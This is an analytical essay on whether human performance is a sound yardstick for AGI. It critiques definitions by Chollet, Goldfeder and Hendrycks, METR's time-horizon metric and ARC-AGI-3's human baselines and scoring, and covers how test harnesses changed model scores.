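This argument works against anyone who calls people generally intelligent despite gaps in their abilities but denies that a machine is, merely because it has gaps too. However, some gaps matter more than others, and a critic can reasonably say that people are general because they can fill theirs. Einstein could have learned Mandarin, whereas a language model normally doesn't change after training and keeps new information only in the text it is working with or in notes.

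Goldfeder and colleagues object that language isn't enough for intelligence. They cite Steve Wozniak's "coffee test", in which a machine must make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Chen and colleagues answer such objections with the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Goldfeder and colleagues could also accept the comparison with people and reject the conclusion. If people aren't general, a machine that matches them isn't general either. At most, Chen and colleagues show that language models are general to the extent that individual people are.

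### Is the human range the only one we can assess?

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that human intelligence is highly specialised but thinks we should measure machines against it anyway. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so a set of athletic tests would produce a physical g factor. Human bodies can also do much that evolution didn't prepare them for, such as climbing Everest or playing basketball. Yet even the fittest person couldn't survive on the surface of Venus or in most other parts of the universe. Chollet thinks the human mind is likewise surprisingly adaptable but unsuited to most conceivable tasks.

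One of his examples is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. People quickly find close to the best route through a few cities on a flat map. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited city. The cities and distances are the same, but the task no longer resembles ordinary navigation. Similarly, people are excellent at fitting flat shapes together, much worse with solid ones, and effectively unable to do it in four dimensions.

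Chollet still defends the human baseline because he thinks we can measure intelligence only over a stated range of tasks. He says tasks relevant to humans are, for now, the only range we can "meaningfully approach and assess". He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put every agent on one absolute scale.

The word "only" is too strong. A computer can check a four-dimensional packing that no person could find, and anyone with a calculator can add up the length of a route. SuperARC also chooses its sequences without regard to what people find easy. Deciding how much each task should count is harder, because no one has found a neutral reference machine. Chollet argues more convincingly that valuing one range of tasks over another is subjective, and that we would have no interest in a system whose abilities didn't overlap with ours.

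That is a good reason to let human interests determine which tasks count, but a weaker one for making human performance the standard on those tasks. Chollet sees no reason to assume that nothing could be more efficient than people.

Chollet also warns against comparing skill alone. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its developers may have supplied the knowledge or given it unlimited practice. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from earlier ones.

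A fair comparison requires similar starting knowledge. Chollet proposes tests that rely only on knowledge people seem to be born with. This includes knowing that objects persist, that some objects pursue goals, and how small numbers and simple shapes work. He accepts that a machine without this knowledge would be at a disadvantage. His tests measure a human-like form of intelligence by design, so a low score on them can't show that a very different kind of mind is unintelligent.

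### A well-educated adult as the target

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It lists ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed, each worth 10 per cent of the score.

In the paper, GPT-4 scores 27 per cent and GPT-5 scores 57 per cent. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total score can hide this kind of gap, since a system that scored 90 per cent but had no long-term memory would resemble a person with amnesia. Both models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to systems released in 2026.

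Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 57 per cent, and less than four months later Chen and colleagues announced that AI had reached human-level intelligence. This disagreement is mostly about criteria rather than new models. Hendrycks and colleagues require every ability on a list, while Chen and colleagues ask whether a system has enough abilities overall. Researchers who agree to use people as the reference can therefore still mean quite different things by "human-level".

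Psychologists built the theory behind the list largely by studying how people's scores on different tests correlate, so the list leaves out abilities that nobody has. That is no problem if the target is a machine with the mental range of a person. The score would mislead only someone who took 100 per cent to mean that a machine could learn anything. Calling the target "human-level AI", as Yampolskiy does, would remove much of that risk.

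Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the choice of term matters because a field's name for its final goal affects what people try to build. They also argue that believing humans are general has led researchers to aim too low, by imitating humans. This is plausible, but they also praise AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind built it while the company's leaders were openly pursuing AGI, so the term evidently didn't stop its developers from working on something no person could do.

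### Does "important" bring people back in?

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which would exceed humans at human tasks and could also adapt to tasks outside the human range that have "utility". They would judge it by how quickly it learns new tasks. They consider this close to Chollet's definition, but they refuse to call it general and reject his view that researchers should measure progress against people.

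They say that a useful definition must describe something feasible, be consistent, and let people measure progress. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no finite system could have strong abilities in all computable environments. But Legg and Hutter proposed a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. For example, we can express a spacecraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, even though no spacecraft can travel that fast.

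Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal keeps human performance as the level to beat, so anyone who applies it still has to find out how well humans do. In the second half of the definition, they added a condition about utility to exclude a potentially infinite number of useless tasks, but they admit that they haven't defined utility. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible definitions, and both also depend on people, because they depend on what people want.

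The missing definition matters because the choice of definition can change which system is better. Suppose one system learns a typical office task in an hour and a typical protein task in 100 hours, while another takes ten hours to learn either. If both kinds of task count equally, the first system averages 50.5 hours and the second ten. If protein tasks have less than about 9 per cent of the weight, the first system has the lower average. Until someone chooses the weights, the proposal doesn't meet its own requirement that progress be measurable.

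Still, it matters whether a definition depends on human interests or on human abilities. People can't work out the shape of a typical protein from its chemical sequence by hand, but they want to know it because it helps them design drugs. A definition based on human interests would include this task, even though one based on human abilities would leave it out. Goldfeder and colleagues escape the limits of human ability by relying on human interests, but they can't also claim to have an objective list of important tasks.

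### Human working time as a unit

Like horsepower, a unit based on human performance can be useful even if people are specialists. It only has to be stable and vary with the quantity being measured. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time as such a unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful ones take. If one person needs 30 minutes for a task and another needs two hours, the geometric mean of their times is one hour, and METR counts it as a one-hour task. It then gives many such tasks to an AI model and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's "time horizon". A model might succeed at 90 per cent of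 four-minute tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 10 per cent of 15-hour tasks. Its time horizon is one hour, even if it finishes the one-hour tasks in two minutes.

The claim that humans are specialists affects the use of human time as a unit of difficulty, because of Moravec's paradox. If a set of tasks mixed long multiplications with recognising faces, human time would be a poor guide to how difficult each task was for a machine. Human time works for METR's tasks because models tend to fail more often as it increases, but this pattern would have to be checked again for other tasks.

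The unit also depends on which humans METR times. In one comparison on its own software, METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a maintainer an hour could therefore count as an 18-hour task, and a model that completed it would look much more capable. Human time also can't measure progress on tasks that no person can do, such as predicting protein shapes.

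### What does it mean that people solve 100 per cent?

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, uses people both to choose the tasks and to score the results. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and, on each turn, presses a key or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. The best AI model scored 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026.

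The developers had ten members of the public try each environment and kept it only if at least two of them independently completed every level. Otherwise, they reworked it. The figure of 100 per cent therefore follows from how they chose the environments. It means that at least two people solved each environment, and it doesn't measure how many environments a typical person can solve.

Suppose each person had only a 10 per cent chance of solving any candidate environment. At least two out of ten people would then succeed on about 26 per cent of the candidates, so about 109 of the 414 that the foundation tested would pass. The developers could truthfully say that humans solve all of these, although a typical person would solve one in ten. The original tests would also overstate the success rate, with an average of 2.3 testers out of ten succeeding in the environments that passed, because the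 selection favours environments whose testers happened to do well.

Real people did much better than that. At least six people solved many of the environments. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten testers solved one public environment and six of twelve solved another.

Results from ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, show how large the difference between "some people" and "most people" can be. Each task uses still images, and the test-taker has to work out a rule from a few examples. *H-ARC* (2024) found that for 790 of the 800 public tasks, or almost 99 per cent, at least one person found the solution within three attempts. But the average person got 76.2 per cent right on the training set and 64.2 per cent on the harder evaluation set. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, kept only tasks that at least two people had solved in two attempts or fewer.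 *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* quotes the ARC-AGI-2 technical paper as saying that, on average, 75 per cent of people who attempted a task solved it.

A perfect score on tasks chosen because people can solve them can't show that people are generally intelligent. Deep Blue would also score 100 per cent on a test made up only of chess problems it had already solved. A test limited to tasks people can solve can show what people can do that a machine can't, but never the reverse.

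### How an average tester scores below "human level"

ARC-AGI-3 scores a player on each level by comparing the number of actions the player took with a human baseline, the median number among people who completed that level. If the baseline is *h* and the player took *a* actions, the level score is (*h*/*a*)², so a player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent. Later levels count for more, and players can get a little extra credit for beating the baseline, but the score for an environment cannot exceed 100 per cent.

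People who fail don't affect the baseline. Suppose ten people try an environment with one level, and five of them complete it in 40, 50, 60, 80 and 100 actions. The baseline is 60. The three fastest people score 100 per cent, the next two score 56 and 36 per cent, and the other five score zero. The average is about 39 per cent, though the published human score would be 100 per cent.

Something similar happened in the real test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public environments. OpenAI was explaining its own model's poor results, so it had an interest in making the human standard look lower. But the scoring rule makes an average well below 100 per cent almost inevitable when some people fail.

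momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the contrast between 100 per cent for humans and less than 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking", a term for adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The criticism is fair as far as the human figure goes. But the selection doesn't explain why the models did so badly. At least two untrained people had completed every environment in half an hour or less, and the leading models could hardly get through any of them. Even if the average person would have scored only 30 per cent, the gap in March 2026 was enormous.

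### The gap closes

The gap closed within about six months, at least under one set of testing conditions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the "Standard" harness and 99.9 per cent with the "Provider Adapter" harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

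This difference had already affected the score of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The original harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves as the history grew. OpenAI found that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public environments from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

It is unclear which harness makes the comparison with people fairer. A person doesn't forget her plan after every move, so preserving the reasoning seems reasonable. But the human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, and a model may be able to keep a far more exact record than a person can remember. Astra's 62.7 per cent is probably above the average person's score anyway. The average tester scored an estimated 48 per cent on the public environments, and Astra was tested on private ones that the foundation describes as much harder.

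With the Provider Adapter harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The comparison depends on the unit, however, because Astra did worse than people on cost. Its 99.9 per cent run, at a slightly lower setting, cost $18,817 for 55 environments, or about $342 each. That is about 26 times the roughly $13 that ARC Prize paid its human testers for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

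ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It also says it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could complete the games.

Astra's results support Goldfeder and colleagues' view that human baselines are most useful early on. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every reasoning setting, so the test barely distinguished between the settings. Because scores were capped, human efficiency had become close to an upper limit. Comparisons between models become more useful at that point. When OpenAI launched Astra's successor in November, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) compared its scores with those of other AI models, not with people's.

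### Which people set the standard?

"Human performance" covers very different groups. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about how AI models reason in visual games, uses three human references, each from a different kind of participant. The first is the ARC-AGI-3 baseline. The second is the median score of 106 people, recruited through the online platform Prolific, on a collection of games called AI GameStore. The third is the accuracy of 16 adults with university degrees on two kinds of puzzle in BabyVision, a visual test.

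| Standard | People who set it | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Members of the public, without tools | Median actions among those who completed the level |
| ARC-AGI-1, in *H-ARC* | Ordinary online workers | 64.2% average on the evaluation set |
| AI GameStore, in *VISTA* | 106 online workers | Median score, set to 100 |
| BabyVision, in *VISTA* | 16 adults with degrees | 92.3% accuracy on two kinds of puzzle |
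| METR's time horizon | Skilled professionals | Average time of successful attempts |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | Set by the definition |
| Goldfeder and colleagues' chess example | Magnus Carlsen | The best play by any human |

Combining experts raises the standard further. Suppose a test covers 100 fields, and the human score in each is that of the best person in the world. If a different person is best in each field, nobody reaches the standard in all of them. Yampolskiy thinks a combined AI would outperform any individual but perhaps not humanity as a whole. Chollet accepts that groups and external tools make people more general, but he considers the increase small compared with universality.

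None of these choices is wrong in itself, but readers need to know which one an evaluation has made. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, says developers should report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. If the human score is neither an average nor the same statistic as the model's score, developers should explain why. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical.

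Developers have often fallen short of this standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports that leading AI companies published in spring 2025. All three included some of the recommended details, but they covered many others inconsistently, and all omitted a few. The finding covers evaluation details in general, so it doesn't show how much of the problem lay in the human baselines.

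By comparison, *ARC-AGI-3* describes its human testing in unusual detail. The 486 participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each environment they solved. The paper explains that it used a median to reduce the effect of unusually fast or slow players. It also discloses that it excluded people who rushed through the games and gave up on the harder ones, which probably made the remaining testers look better. It is unclear why the paper reports only 2,893 attempts, since ten people for each of 414 candidate environments would make 4,140. The exclusions may account for some of the difference, as may a rule that counted only attempts of more than 30 actions.
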